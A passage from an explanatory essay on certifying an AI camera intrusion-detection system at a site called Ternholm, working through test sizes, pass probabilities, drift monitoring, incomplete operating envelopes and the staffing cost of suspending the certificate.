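Four zones, two kinds of weather and three ways of moving (walking, running and crawling) make 24 combinations. Testing each combination with 30 crossings takes 720 crossings in total. If each crossing takes three people 15 minutes, the tests require 540 staff hours. If the detection rate in any combination were below 80 percent, the system would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

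The 80 percent figure is lower than the NRC's goal of 90 percent, but it applies to the weakest tested combination instead of a mixture. The test is also fairly hard to pass. A system that detects 99 percent of intruders in every combination would pass about 92 percent of the time, and one that detects 98 percent would pass only 59 percent.

The drift monitor could use the betting method, with a limit of 400 for each camera. If the daily summaries are exchangeable while nothing has changed, the chance that any of the four cameras ever gives a false signal is at most 1 percent. But even if every new day's rank were 0.9, a signal would take 18 days. Ternholm therefore also needs a visibility meter and a weather station, which can suspend the certificate within minutes.

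The seeded tests are more likely to reveal a problem in one zone. If detection in one zone fell to 50 percent while the others stayed at 98 percent, the chance of at least three misses in a four-week round would be about 59 percent. The chance of this happening in at least one of three rounds would be about 93 percent. If nothing had changed, the chance of a needless suspension in a year would be about 9 percent.

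Ternholm can approve some changes in advance, much as the EU AI Act allows for planned learning. The site could run its acceptance tests at the highest alarm threshold it ever intends to use. Lowering the threshold later cannot reduce the same model's detection rate, so the claim would still hold, though nuisance alarms would increase. A retrained model would need new tests.

A similar certificate for employee logs would have to be narrower. A firm could test whether its software flags simulated thefts of a stated kind and size, and could limit daily alerts. It couldn't honestly give a detection rate for real insiders, because it would have too few known cases.

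### When the envelope is incomplete

*Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) recommends that training and validation data cover the possible range of inputs, but nobody can list every condition that matters. Ternholm's staff may think of fog and snow but not of steam from a new vent or a spider's web in front of the lens.

Frequent tests are more likely to discover unlisted conditions. If such a condition is present 5 percent of the time, 12 monthly sessions have a 46 percent chance of meeting it at least once in a year. Spreading the same work over 52 weekly sessions raises the chance to 93 percent, assuming that the condition comes and goes independently of the schedule. This supports testing on varied dates, but a crossing in those conditions may still succeed by luck, so the tests don't prove that the list is complete.

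A listed condition can also be too broad. Dry weather, for example, includes mornings when thermal crossover hides people from the cameras. If only two of the 30 test crossings in dry weather happen at such a time, the system can miss both and still pass. The certificate should therefore list thermal crossover as a separate condition or exclude it, in which case the fallback applies.

An operator could abuse exclusions by making the envelope so narrow that any system passes, so the certificate should state how many hours of the previous year fell inside the envelope. The fallback needs its own staged tests, because an opponent who knows the certificate's terms can wait to attack until the certificate is suspended.

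### The cost of suspension

Suppose conditions at Ternholm are outside the envelope for 12 percent of the year, or about 1,050 hours. If the fallback needs two extra guards, they work about 2,100 hours between them. The acceptance tests take 540 hours and a year of weekly crossings takes 195, so suspension accounts for almost three-quarters of the total.

This gives the site a good reason to test in worse weather. Adding fog to the acceptance tests would take another 360 crossings, or 270 staff hours. If fog caused half of the excluded hours and the system passed, Ternholm would save about 1,050 guard hours a year. If the system failed, the tests would show that the site still needs the guards in fog.

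The cost also gives managers a reason to ignore a drift signal or to avoid recording poor visibility. Automatic records and an outside reviewer would make both harder. An operator may similarly postpone an urgent security update to avoid new tests. The certificate could allow such updates at once, with the fallback in place until the tests are finished.

An opponent may cause suspensions on purpose, for example by making smoke near the fence until the guards are tired or stop taking the alerts seriously. Suspending only the affected zone limits the number of guards needed. Repeated suspensions without an obvious natural cause should also prompt a search outside the fence.
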